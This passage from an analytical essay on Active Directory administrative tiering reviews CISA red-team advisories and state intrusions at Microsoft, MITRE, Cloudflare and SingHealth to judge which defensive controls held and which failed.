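Recruiting an existing employee is harder to document. Peter Williams was a general manager at Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies and is owned by the defense contractor L3Harris. Over three years he stole at least eight components of such tools and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million and other property, according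 to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* puts his employer's loss at $35 million.

Williams may well have sought a buyer himself. ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the broker knew who he was. His case is therefore not evidence of a state recruiting anyone, but it shows that a senior employee of a company with strong reasons to guard its secrets could sell them for years, and that a government may be able to use a broker to buy secrets it would struggle to steal.

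Talos recommends stricter identity checks in hiring, monitoring for unusual behavior and controls on copying data. Requiring a second person to approve the most sensitive actions would also help. A state can't depend on insiders, because it has to find someone with the right access who is willing to help, and anyone it asks may report the approach.

### How often states take the costlier route

These cases show that other routes exist and that some states have used them, but not that a state will pay for one whenever tiering closes the cheapest route. Suppose ten operations have budgets of 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 9 and 30 units. All ten can go ahead when the cheapest route costs 1 unit, but only three can if tiering raises the minimum to 5. Tiering then stops seven of the operations, but the targets of the other three are still at risk.

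The budgets are invented, and there is little real evidence on how often states use each route. Talos writes that states "more commonly" use legitimate credentials than unknown flaws or supply-chain attacks, but gives no numbers. It also lists supply-chain compromise as one of the ways states get those credentials, so its comparison does not cleanly separate routes that take few resources from those that take many.

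SolarWinds is more informative, because investigators linked the same SVR operators to simpler methods. In some incidents that fit the campaign, CISA found that the intruders had got in by guessing passwords or by using poorly secured administrator credentials. The SVR group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard also started by trying common passwords on many accounts when it later broke into Microsoft itself, an intrusion disclosed in January 2024. If capable operators prefer easy routes when they are open, closing those routes forces them to put in more effort.

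A method that takes substantial resources to develop can also stop working everywhere at once. After the Orion compromise was discovered in December 2020, Microsoft and other companies took over the domain that the malicious component contacted, and CISA wrote that this ended any future use of the implants that relied on it. An operator who uses such a method against a minor target risks being unable to use it against important ones.

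Two things weaken this reply. First, investigators can only count the intrusions they find, and the SolarWinds campaign ran from at least March 2020 until December before it became public. If costly routes are better hidden, they are more common than the published cases suggest. Second, a poisoned update can reach many organizations, so the operator can spread its cost across them. An update that costs 800 units is too expensive for a single target with a value of 10, but if it opens 100 targets worth pursuing, it costs 8 for each. An organization that wouldn't justify a supply-chain attack alone may still fall to one because it uses the same software as many other targets.

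## What government red teams did against partly tiered networks

Red-team assessments, which are authorized simulated intrusions, are the closest thing to a direct test of these controls. Four CISA advisories, published between February 2023 and August 2026, describe assessments of five American organizations. CISA's team took control of the Windows domain at all five. Nobody has shown that any of them had full tiering, so the results don't show whether it would have stopped the team. But several had parts of it, and CISA describes where those parts held.

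Two of the advisories describe tests that follow the same plan over about three months. A few staff members know about the test and choose the most sensitive systems as targets. The team first tries to reach those systems unnoticed. It then deliberately takes conspicuous actions, such as creating new administrator accounts, to see whether the defenders react.

### Taking administrators' workstations through the software that manages them

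CISA (2023) describes a 2022 assessment of a large infrastructure organization with sites across the United States. CISA judged its defences mature. The organization ran regular penetration tests and fixed what they found, and CISA's red team could not find an easy way in through any of its more than three million internet addresses. The administrators of its most sensitive systems used workstations with their own firewalls, and those systems were on separate networks.

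The team got in by phishing seven employees, two of whom ran its software. From one of their workstations, it found that several employees could administer a document-sharing server with their everyday accounts. It phished those employees too, and one fell for it, which gave the team control of the server.

That server was one of 52 machines with a Windows setting that keeps a copy of the login ticket of every account that connects. The team got a domain controller to connect to the server, took its ticket, and used it to copy the domain administrators' password hashes. The team also copied the key the domain uses to sign tickets. Nobody had changed that key in over ten years, and the team could use it to forge logins for the rest of the test.

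Tiering would probably have interrupted this route at the document server, because an employee could not have administered it from her everyday account. Dedicated workstations would not have stopped the next step. The team took the domain controller's own ticket, so it made no difference where the domain administrators worked or how well they protected their passwords. To prevent this step, someone had to notice that the document server, and others like it, could be used to take over the domain. The organization could then have removed the setting or, following the clean source principle, moved the servers into Tier 0.

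After taking control of the domain, the team turned to two sensitive systems that the organization had set as targets. It planned to reach them from their administrators' workstations, which the organization controlled through device-management software. The team took over one of that software's servers and found a password in a script, but a single sign-on page kept it from logging in with it. The team then raised a user's permissions directly in the software's database and used the software to install its own program on the workstations with root access, meaning complete control of the machine.

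On one workstation, CISA's team found an open connection to a bastion host, the jump server in front of the first target. It could not use the connection directly, and the phase ended before it could try a workaround. On another workstation, it found what looked like passwords for the second target, but that system also required a second-factor code, and the team ran out of time there too. The team believes such open connections could have let it into any system the workstations' users could reach.

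The second-factor prompt was the clearest success in this test, because it stopped a team that already controlled both the domain and the administrator's workstation from logging in with a stolen password. It would not have prevented the team from taking over a session the administrator had already opened, which the team might well have managed with a few more weeks.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, comes closer to a test of dedicated workstations. It covers about three months of red team work at another infrastructure organization. CISA listed as a strength that administrators had separate accounts for privileged and routine work. Passwords were also strong, and the team could not crack those of any of the 115 service accounts it tried. Phishing failed because a security product the team did not know about blocked the team's software.

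The team got in through a hidden control page on a web server, probably left there during an earlier program that invited outsiders to look for flaws. From that server, the team could read hundreds of Linux users' home directories, where it found 61 private keys, which work much like passwords. The keys gave it access to two accounts with full control of hundreds of servers. Separate privileged accounts offer little protection if their keys are stored in a shared folder. About two weeks after getting in, the team took control of a domain controller, again by making the controller connect to a server that stored its ticket.

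The organization then set the team a new target: the workstations its administrators used to manage sensitive networks that the team could not reach from its current position. The team compromised them through Microsoft's software-distribution system, which managed most of the domain's Windows machines. CISA does not say whether staff also used the workstations for email, so they may not have been fully dedicated to administration. But the team could have compromised a fully dedicated workstation the same way if the same system installed its software.

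The team hoped that an administrator would carry one of the compromised workstations into a more sensitive network and that the machine would connect back from there. The team kept its access for several weeks and checked where the machines connected from. It never saw one connect from a new network, and it eventually lost contact with all of them. CISA does not know whether the machines stayed where they were or moved somewhere they could not reach the team's servers from.

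The team also looked for a way into the network that held the organization's industrial equipment but found none. It did reach a database that collected readings from the equipment, and it could have falsified data that the organization used to make decisions. The team used credentials from an employee's folder to open a monitoring screen, but had little time left to explore it.

In both tests the team took the domain first and the administrators' workstations afterwards. Dedicated workstations are meant to stop an intruder on the way to the domain. Anyone who already controls the domain, or a management system that serves the workstations, can usually take the workstations as well. So neither test shows dedicated workstations failing at their main job, but both show that the software managing them needs at least as much protection as the workstations themselves. Organizations may find that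 hard to provide.

### A jump server that two groups of administrators shared

In 2023, CISA's red team tested a large federal agency under a program called SILENTSHIELD (CISA, 2024). The agency's security staff had no warning. For about five months the team copied the methods of sophisticated state groups, adding cruder ones once it had reached its first goals. It then spent three months helping the defenders improve.

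Part of the agency's network ran on Solaris, an operating system for servers. The team got into that part through a known flaw that the agency had not patched, and eventually controlled all of it. This gave the team months of access to sensitive applications and databases. But it could not move from there into the Windows network, because it had no working Windows credentials. Separate accounts contained the team, as tiering is meant to do, at least for a while. CISA thinks an adversary could probably have reached the Windows network by guessing passwords for long enough, since several Windows service accounts had weak ones, or by obtaining stolen credentials elsewhere.

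The team got into the Windows systems separately, by phishing. It found a list of passwords that a former employee had left on an open file share. One belonged to an account with domain administrator rights over the parent domain, the directory above the agency's own. Another belonged to an account that administered most of the servers. Nobody had changed either password in over eight years.

CISA reports that the agency's identity-management system hampered the team by blocking the reuse of stolen hashes and tickets. This is useful evidence because tiering is aimed at the same techniques. The team got around the system by using plaintext passwords to log in to accounts that nobody had enrolled in it, and in other cases by taking over the sessions of users who were already logged in.

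The agency's jump servers were the closest thing to tiering in the four advisories. Workstation and server administrators connected through different jump servers, but server and domain administrators occasionally shared one. The red team used stolen credentials to take over a jump server for server administrators. When a domain administrator logged in, the team stole the session and used it to reach a domain controller and copy the entire domain's credentials.

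The team needed only an occasional exception to the tiering, because it could wait for one. If the agency had enforced its tiers with technical controls, the domain administrator's login to that jump server would have failed, leaving the team no session to steal.

The team might still have taken the domain. It already had the password to a powerful account in the parent domain, although enforced tiers there should have made that account useless outside Tier 0. It had also targeted the agency's software-distribution server and stolen its administrators' credentials. CISA does not say whether that server could install programs on the domain controllers. If it could, the team could have used it to bypass the jump servers. The rest of the network would not have slowed the team much. Internal servers could connect to almost any other machine in the domain, and the most sensitive machines the team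 reached had no noticeable extra protection.

The team also tried to get into the networks of partner organizations connected to the agency's domain. At the first partner, it cracked a service account's weak password, but the account had too few rights for the team to get any further there. The team could still use the account to look up accounts at a second partner connected to the first, where it cracked the password of a highly privileged account and got onto a machine.

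CISA essentially recommends tiering. It advises organizations to let administrators manage critical systems only through role-specific accounts, and only from particular workstations or parts of the network. CISA does not report a second attack on a network set up this way, so its advice is based on what went wrong in this test rather than on a demonstration that the remedy works.

### Nearly the same attack on two organizations

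In August 2026 CISA published the results of two assessments it had run at the same time with nearly identical methods (WaterISAC, *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*, 2026). Organization A is in the government services sector, and Organization B is a water and wastewater utility. Both had asked for the test (Bennet, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, 2026). It is unclear whether either used tiering.

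IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the red team got into Organization A. A web application had default passwords, which allowed the team to send phishing emails from an internal address and get onto four workstations. The organization's certificate service had a fault that let any user request a certificate in someone else's name. The team requested certificates for privileged accounts and took control of the domain. It then found readable passwords on an administrator's workstation and non-expiring keys to the organization's Amazon cloud account.

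Restricting where administrators may log in does not fix a faulty certificate service, though it might have made the certificates harder to use if the domain had refused Tier 0 logins from ordinary machines. The better remedy is to put the service in Tier 0 and check its settings. The clean source principle requires this because a service that can issue a certificate in a domain administrator's name can control the domain.

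At Organization B, the defenders caught the red team's first program and took three machines off the network, in 10, 2 and 20 minutes according to IntelFusions. The test then continued as an assumed breach, in which the red team is given a foothold at the start. According to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026), the utility's own staff supplied the foothold, and the team took control of the domain from there.

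Press reports of the same test can seem contradictory because the utility stopped the intrusion that the team started on its own, then lost its domain to one that began inside its network. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) treats the utility as a success, while *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) counts both organizations as fully compromised.

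Paganini also reports that, at the utility, the team found credentials for a bastion host on another jump server. The bastion host had no outbound internet access, so the team's program could not contact its operators, and the defenders quarantined the machine. This is the clearest example in the four advisories of a restricted administrative machine and an attentive security team working together.

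Both organizations also left routes open in the cloud, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Neither applied Microsoft's conditional access rules to the cloud accounts that programs use. Expert Insights reports that CISA's team has never seen an organization do so in any assessment. An organization could therefore sort all its human administrators into tiers and still leave a program's account with broad rights that an intruder can use from anywhere.

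### What the controls did, and what the monitoring did

| Organization | Separation of administrators | What held | How the team took the domain | What defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure organization, 2022 | Firewalled workstations and separate networks for sensitive systems | A second-factor prompt, until time ran out | A server that stored a domain controller's ticket | Nothing at first, then 3 of 13 deliberate provocations |
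| Federal agency, 2023 | Jump servers partly separated by role | Separate credentials for Solaris and Windows | An administrator's session on a shared jump server | Scattered signs, but no active investigation after five months |
| Infrastructure organization, advisory of November 2024 | Separate accounts for privileged work | The industrial network | A server that stored a domain controller's ticket | Much of the activity on Linux after a tip, little on Windows |
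| Organization A, advisory of August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Certificates in other users' names | No response |
| Organization B, advisory of August 2026 | Jump server and bastion host, otherwise unclear | A bastion host without internet access | A foothold that staff supplied | The first three machines within 20 minutes, and later the bastion host |

The federal agency was the only network where the decisive step toward the domain involved an administrator's stolen session. At two others the team used a domain controller's ticket, and at Organization A it used the certificate service. A narrow form of tiering that only restricts where administrators log in would have blocked the decisive step at the agency. It would also have blocked the earlier step in 2022, which relied on employees administering a server from their everyday accounts.

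Full tiering would cover all four of these routes, but only if the organization knows what can control Tier 0. None of the four organizations had found its own dangerous settings in time, and the 2022 organization had missed them despite regular penetration tests. Anyone who expects full tiering to stop an intruder like CISA's team is therefore assuming that the organization has searched its own network thoroughly.

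The measures that held were a second factor, credentials that work on only one system, a network with no connection to the others and a bastion host without internet access. All of these can keep working after an intruder controls the domain. By contrast, the agency's separation of jump servers depended on domain administrators always choosing the right one. This pattern comes from a handful of incidents, and an intruder with more time might have got past the measures that held. Still, the pattern suggests that the most valuable systems should have some protection that does not depend on the domain.

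Blocking internet access seems to take especially little effort. In the 2022 test, most servers, including domain controllers, could connect freely to the internet, and at the federal agency most machines could reach large parts of Amazon's cloud. But blocking access is not enough by itself. On the agency's Solaris network, the team reached several sensitive servers that had no internet access by relaying its traffic through machines that did. The organization in the November 2024 advisory kept most of its Linux systems off the internet but left an internal relay open to all of them.

 

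Monitoring was mostly poor. In 2022 the organization caught none of the team's activity in the first phase, though CISA lists some of the riskier steps that defenders could have noticed, from phishing to copying the domain's credentials. The team then deliberately tried to provoke a response 13 times, and the organization did not react to ten of the attempts. In the other three, staff isolated a machine that was collecting directory data, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four users reported a simulated ransomware attack.

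In one of the ten provocations, the team used a stolen domain administrator's account to run a program on a domain controller from an ordinary workstation, and nobody responded. CISA's November 2024 advisory also records no response to the same provocation. Enforced tiering would block that login, and an alert for it would be easy to write. Without such an alert, the extra steps that tiering adds give defenders almost no extra chance of detection, regardless of the calculated odds.

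At the federal agency, the security tools worked better than the staff's routines. Security software quarantined several of the programs used by CISA's red team, including the first phishing payload, but staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd behavior on the Solaris servers without telling the security team. The red team watched the investigation and reinstalled its access elsewhere. After five months, CISA had to tell the security team that it was in the network.

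In the November 2024 advisory, monitoring helped defenders cut the red team back to four machines over several weeks. They started hunting after CISA told the organization about the flaw and the hidden control page, and they spotted a stolen key because someone was using it at unusual times. The team spent much of its time rebuilding its access. The defenders then stood down by agreement so that the test could continue, so nobody knows whether they would have removed the team completely. Doing so would have required shutting down a critical server, with downtime for hundreds of systems. The defenders also succeeded mostly on Linux, while the team moved through the Windows domain with little opposition.

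The same organization had an alert for new domain administrator accounts, but it was switched off when the red team created one. After staff turned it on, the team repeated the step and the alert appeared.

The two organizations in the August 2026 advisory come closest to a controlled comparison. At Organization A, false alarms made real alerts hard to spot. IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* reports that staff closed one genuine alert because they could not identify the server's owner. Crystal Morin of Sysdig, a security company, told IT Pro that the difference between the two organizations "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA attributed it to both operating procedures and the use of technology, which seems more plausible. The organizations differ in too many ways for one pair of tests to establish the cause.

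Still, it is fairly clear that the controls delayed the team or kept it out of particular systems, while only attentive defenders removed it from machines it had already reached. Monitoring also had limits, since Organization B's quick reactions did not protect its domain once the team had a foothold.

### How far these tests can carry the argument

The time limits make the controls look stronger than they were, because a delay of a few weeks can defeat a three-month test but matter very little to a state. In 2022, the team had plans for both sensitive systems when the first phase ended. An operator with years available, as Volt Typhoon had, would probably have tried every workaround that CISA's team had to leave untested.

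The weaknesses the team exploited bias the results in the other direction. The published routes relied on phishing, default passwords, unpatched flaws and well-known configuration mistakes. CISA describes no use of an unknown software flaw, a tampered software update or a bribed employee. The tests therefore confirm Joyce's point that an intruder rarely needs unusual techniques against an ordinary network. They cannot show whether the team would still have succeeded after an organization had fixed those mistakes.

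The rules of the tests also made them different from real state operations. In two of them, CISA told the organization about the flaw it had used to get in, which no state would do. At Organization B, the team was given a foothold after failing to keep one on its own. But a red team can be bolder than a real operator because it doesn't risk losing a secret source of access or causing diplomatic trouble if it is noticed.

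The five organizations are not a representative sample, because CISA chooses which assessments to publish and has good reason to pick instructive failures. In its November 2024 advisory, CISA says that gaining access to Active Directory is not unusual in most of its engagements, and that defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively are rare. It does not say whether those few defenders used tiering.

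## What investigations found after state intrusions at well-defended organizations

State operators broke into Microsoft, MITRE, Cloudflare and Singapore's largest healthcare group, all of which had at least some special protection for administrative access. These operators had no deadline, whereas CISA's red teams had to stop after a few months and faced organizations that had left well-known weaknesses unfixed. Most of what we know about the protection comes from the victims, which have an interest in making their defences look good, though official inquiries examined two of the cases.

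### Storm-0558 and Microsoft's signing key

In May and June 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes at 22 organizations and about 500 related personal accounts. The victims included US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It forged its logins with one of Microsoft's keys, which could open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, the company's cloud email service. The SVR had also forged logins at some SolarWinds victims, but it had needed a key from each victim's server.

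According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company keeps its production systems in an isolated environment. Employees who work there pass background checks and use dedicated accounts, secure workstations and a hardware second factor. They can't use email or browse the web in that environment, and they get only the access each task requires, for only as long as the task requires it. As described, this is close to full tiering and in some ways stricter. But Microsoft wrote the description in the present tense after the key was stolen. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft did not say when it had introduced each control.

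Microsoft first explained the theft like this:

1. In April 2021 the system that signed consumer logins crashed and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump.
2. The software should have removed any keys from the dump, but a timing fault left this one in.
3. Staff moved the dump to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet. Microsoft's scanning tools did not notice the key.
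4. Storm-0558 took over the corporate account of an engineer who could reach that environment, and copied the key.

Microsoft called this the most probable route, although it no longer had logs that could show the theft.

If this explanation is right, the secure workstations worked as intended but made no difference. The group didn't need access to the higher tier because Microsoft's own staff had moved the key to a lower one. Tiering forbids exposing a powerful credential this way, but organizations usually enforce the rule by restricting where administrators log in, which doesn't prevent someone from copying out a file for debugging.

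In March 2024 Microsoft corrected the explanation, saying it had not found any crash dump that contained the key. The timing fault had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key was in it. Microsoft had also described moving such dumps as standard practice, but now wrote that it had meant only that its rules did not forbid this at the time. It kept a more general version as its leading hypothesis, in which some operational error let the key out and the group found it through the engineer's account.

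The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that Microsoft realized soon after publishing its explanation that parts of it were wrong, but didn't correct it for six months. The Board, a US government body with members from industry, interviewed 20 organizations and had Microsoft's full cooperation. According to the Board, Microsoft no longer thought the crash dump was more probable than other explanations. Nine months after the intrusion was discovered, the company was still investigating 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when it was created and that an adversary had a quantum computer that could break the encryption.

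The evidence for the engineer's account is better. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks before Microsoft bought the company in 2020 and gave the engineer corporate credentials. The group used a captured login token to enter Microsoft's corporate network as the engineer and had access from April to August 2021. It read documents about identity systems and the management of Microsoft's cloud.

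This was ordinary session theft from a compromised machine, and tiering assumes that some machines on a corporate network will be compromised this way. It matters more whether anything on that network led to the key. Microsoft suspects that something did, mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by the group into its network, but it has no direct evidence.

The case's implications for tiering depend on how and when the group obtained the key. If the key got out in a file, the barrier around the administrators may have held while data handling failed. If the group took over an administrator's session in the production environment, the controls failed at their main purpose. If an insider took the key, that person might already have had a secure workstation. And if the group took the key soon after 2016, some of the controls may not have existed yet.

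Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had breached the signing system, and it considers an insider unlikely. But it lacked the records to determine how or when the key was stolen, so its failure to find a breach is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. No one can rule out that the group took other keys.

### What would have limited the stolen key

The Cyber Safety Review Board found out much more about why the key still worked than about how the group got it. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. It replaced its consumer keys by hand and infrequently, and stopped altogether in 2021 after a large outage linked to that process. The responsible teams received no alerts about the age of active keys. The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. That conclusion holds however the group got the key.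 Even in Microsoft's original explanation, the crash came a month after the planned retirement date.

The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing its consumer and enterprise keys in one place, for applications that served both kinds of customer. The mail system adopted this arrangement in 2022, and its developers wrongly assumed that a software library checked whether the right kind of key had signed a token. Without that mistake, Storm-0558 could not have used the key to read mail at the State Department, Commerce or any other organization with enterprise accounts.

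Other cloud providers had measures that would have reduced the damage. The Board's list includes replacing keys automatically, storing them in hardware modules and limiting each key to a single customer. Google had redesigned its identity system so that, as far as possible, it assigns and records an identifier for each credential it issues. A forged credential would have no such record. Like the measures that worked in the CISA tests, these do not depend on the administrative controls.

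Microsoft's spokesperson replied that well-resourced states attack continuously and face little deterrence, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber review board blames cascading Microsoft failures for Chinese hack*. Google has linked at least one entity tied to the intruders to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and to the 2011 theft of login secrets from the security company RSA. The Aurora group had tried to learn how companies manage their login keys and which engineers work on them. But this history also supports the Board's criticism. By 2021 Microsoft had had more than a decade to prepare for a state that steals login keys, and the Board found that the other large providers had used that time better.

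The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion on 15 and 16 June 2023, partly through an alert that its staff had written and named Big Yellow Taxi. The alert, which flagged unusual access to mailboxes, had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway. They could write it only because the department paid for a more expensive licence that included the necessary log. The Commerce Department had no such licence, so it could not look back at what the group had done in its mailboxes.

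Microsoft blocked the key later that month and almost immediately saw the group try phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. While the key worked, the group had no reason to phish, because it could forge another login with almost no effort. Losing the key pushed it back to a method that ordinary defences, including dedicated workstations, have a much better chance of stopping.

### Midnight Blizzard and an old test account

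In January 2024, while the Cyber Safety Review Board was still at work, Microsoft disclosed that the SVR's Midnight Blizzard group had read some of its corporate email, including that of senior officials. Nearly two months later, the company said the group had also accessed some of its source code and internal systems. The Board did not investigate this intrusion, but cited it as a further sign that Microsoft had not given security enough priority.

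Microsoft reported that the password the group guessed let it into an old test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud set up for trials. The group then reached the corporate mailboxes through an application that had far more access than it needed.

Under the clean source principle, the old test account belonged in a high tier, whether or not Microsoft had thought of it that way, because it could be used to reach an application that could read executives' email. Such an application is easy to overlook because a test tenant holds nothing valuable and people treat it as unimportant.

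A dedicated workstation could not have stopped Midnight Blizzard once the group controlled the application. As in CISA's latest tests, the weak point was a program's account, which no administrator logs in to from a keyboard. The intrusion is not evidence that the group could defeat tiering, since guessing a password takes little skill. Microsoft could have closed the route by deleting the old application or removing its excess permissions, but any organization with thousands of applications will tend to postpone such tedious work.

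### MITRE's research network

Intruders entered NERVE, a network used for research and experiments by MITRE, whose catalogue recommends keeping privileged accounts within their tiers. SC Media's *MITRE shares lessons on VMware rogue VMs used in its own cyberattack* attributes the intrusion to UNC5221, a Chinese state-sponsored group, and reports that MITRE discovered it in April 2024, about three months after it began.

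According to MITRE's *Infiltrating Defenses* (2024), the group exploited two previously unknown flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access gateway, to bypass the second authentication factor. It then used a compromised administrator account to move through the network's VMware systems, which run many virtual machines on shared hardware. It installed backdoors there and collected more credentials.

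A second factor at the gateway protects only against intruders who go through the login page. A flaw in the gateway itself lets them skip that page, as Volt Typhoon had already done with other devices. According to Security Affairs' *MITRE December 2023 attack*, MITRE had followed vendor and government advice on securing its Ivanti system but missed the attackers' move into VMware.

These systems, like the vCenter server that Volt Typhoon reached, control other machines and need the same protection as the most important machines they control. It is unclear whether NERVE's administrators had dedicated workstations, or how the group obtained the account. The group got around a second authentication factor and misused an administrator's account, but the case does not necessarily show that it defeated full tiering.

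The boundary around NERVE was more effective. MITRE said the group tried to move further between mid-February and mid-March but could not reach other resources, SecurityWeek reports. MITRE's main business network and its partners' systems were unaffected, according to Security Affairs. A month of failed attempts is better evidence that a boundary works than the absence of intruders who may never have tried to cross it. But the evidence that the attempts failed comes from MITRE, which did not notice the group for about three months and presumably reconstructed the attempts afterwards from whatever traces the group had left.

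### Cloudflare's forgotten credentials

The most detailed account of an operator being kept out of some systems comes from Cloudflare, whose global network carries traffic for many websites. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, traces the intrusion to an October 2023 breach at Okta, a company that manages logins, in which an intruder obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare replaced nearly all of them, but left one access token and three service accounts unchanged because staff wrongly believed nobody used them. An intruder began trying these four credentials on 14 November.

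The credentials gave the intruder access to:

- the internal wiki, where he opened 202 of 194,100 pages;
- the bug database, where he read 36 of about two million tickets;
- the source code system, where he viewed 120 of 11,904 repositories and copied 76 of them to a server he controlled;
- a separate cloud environment with no customer data and no connection to the global network.

The intruder at Cloudflare failed to get into its Okta system, its customer dashboard and a server in a new data center in São Paulo. The systems for building and releasing software, configuring the network and raising alerts were also out of reach. Cloudflare believes the intruder worked for a state, which it does not name, and mainly wanted lasting access to its global network, which the intruder did not gain.

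Prince and his colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys. The stolen credentials belonged to programs, which log in without a security key, so the keys could not stop the intruder from using them. He was contained at that point because the accounts had few rights outside the wiki, bug database and source code. He then searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token" and read tickets about bypassing the second factor, apparently looking for a way to log in elsewhere. The keys were probably more useful against this step, because an employee's password alone would not have been enough.

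The intruder could try to reach the São Paulo server because Cloudflare had not enforced an access rule. Something else blocked the attempt, but the published account does not explain what. Cloudflare sent the equipment back to its manufacturers and, although they found no sign of the intruder, replaced it.

Cloudflare credits its access controls with limiting the intrusion, but it sells controls of that kind and so had a commercial reason to give this explanation. The security company CrowdStrike reviewed the intrusion independently and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. That review supports Cloudflare's account of which systems the intruder reached more strongly than its explanation of why the intruder got no further.

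The intruder also ran out of time. On 16 November he created an account disguised as an ordinary employee's. On 22 November he used a service account with administrator rights over the bug database to install Sliver, a widely available remote-control tool. At 15:58 the next day, he added that service account to an administrator group, and an automatic alert reached the security team at 16:00. The team disabled the service account 35 minutes later and the fake employee account 48 minutes after that. Sliver stayed on the server until the following day, and the last sign of the intruder came almost 19 hours after the alert.

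At Cloudflare, the limited rights of the stolen accounts delayed the intruder for just over a week, and an alert for new administrators ended his access before he found a way around those limits. He had spent much of that week reading about how Cloudflare manages its network and secrets, so he might have got further with another month. An alert for new administrators is one of the simplest a security team can have, but it was switched off in one of CISA's tests.

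As far as anyone can tell, the intruder never reached the systems he wanted, but Cloudflare still had to deal with what he had learned. It replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of him and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. Much of its technical staff worked on this until 5 January, a response few organizations could match.

Whether this counts as a success also depends on what the organization is protecting. Cloudflare says its source code is not especially valuable because it publishes much of it. It worried mainly that the code might contain passwords or flaws. The same intrusion could have been disastrous for a company whose most valuable asset is in its repositories.

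### SingHealth: sixteen days between the first sign and the theft

In 2018 an attacker stole the personal details of almost 1.5 million SingHealth patients, and medication records for about 159,000 of them. The attacker repeatedly looked up the records of Singapore's prime minister. A Committee of Inquiry led by retired judge Richard Magnus published its findings in January 2019 (Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Public Report of the COI into the cyber attack on Singapore Health*, 2019). It judged the attacker to be skilled, persistent and well resourced. Ee's *Prevention Is No Cure* describes the attacker as linked to a state.

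According to the committee's executive summary, reproduced in *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019), the attacker first infected a workstation in August 2017, probably by phishing, and then waited several months. Between December 2017 and June 2018, he spread through the network and took over many accounts, including those of domain administrators. Staff reached the patient database through intermediate machines called Citrix servers, which worked much like jump servers, although ordinary users also connected through them.

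SingHealth's IT company, IHiS, had a process requiring administrators to use a second factor on the Citrix servers, but it was still possible to log in as an administrator by other routes without one. The attacker used those routes and didn't have to steal a session or defeat the second factor. An organization that counts how many of its administrators have a second factor could miss this problem, because the server may still accept logins without one even when every administrator has it.

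IHiS learned from a penetration test in early 2017, months before the attack, that administrator passwords were weak and that the network did not sufficiently separate administrative access to critical servers, including the domain controller and the Citrix servers. IHiS mismanaged the repairs, and some of the faults remained when the attacker arrived. The tier boundary was therefore known to be incomplete, and the attacker did not have to overcome a well-built one.

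The attacker moved around the rest of the network with administrators' accounts, but the database required separate credentials, which kept him out for several weeks. He began trying to query it from the Citrix servers in May 2018 and obtained valid credentials only on 26 June, probably through a coding flaw in the medical records software. He could then query the database over a network connection that IHiS had kept for administrative tools and that the committee considered unnecessary.

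Those weeks gave the defenders their opportunity:

| Date in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Administrators notice unauthorized logins to the Citrix servers and failed attempts on the database |
| 12, 13 and 26 June | They notice similar activity |
| 26 June | The attacker obtains database credentials |
| 27 June | He begins stealing records |
| 4 July | An administrator notices suspicious queries, and colleagues help block them |
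| 9 July | Staff inform IHiS's senior management |
| 10 July | The company informs Singapore's Cyber Security Agency |

The attack lasted more than ten months, but the defenders could still have prevented the theft in the 16 days after they first noticed something wrong. Several administrators spotted the activity but did not recognize it as the work of an advanced attacker, and IHiS had no reporting framework for them to follow. The manager responsible for security incidents delayed reporting because he expected more pressure on himself and his team once the situation became known. Another officer, who should have assessed the evidence, left the decision to him.

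This is the clearest example in these cases of a control that delayed and exposed an attacker without stopping him. Better separation of administrators might have lengthened the delay, but a few more weeks probably would not have helped, because the people who received the warnings did not act on them in time.

The committee thought that an organization may be unable to keep such an attacker out of its network, but that his success in taking the data was "not inevitable". It recommended that all administrators use a second factor for administrative tasks, and that SingHealth limit who can log in to domain controllers. These are sensible remedies for the faults the committee found by tracing the route he took. But he had custom tools and had already shown that he would try several methods, so he might have found another route. The committee was cautious on this point, writing that fixing the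 faults would have made his task more difficult.

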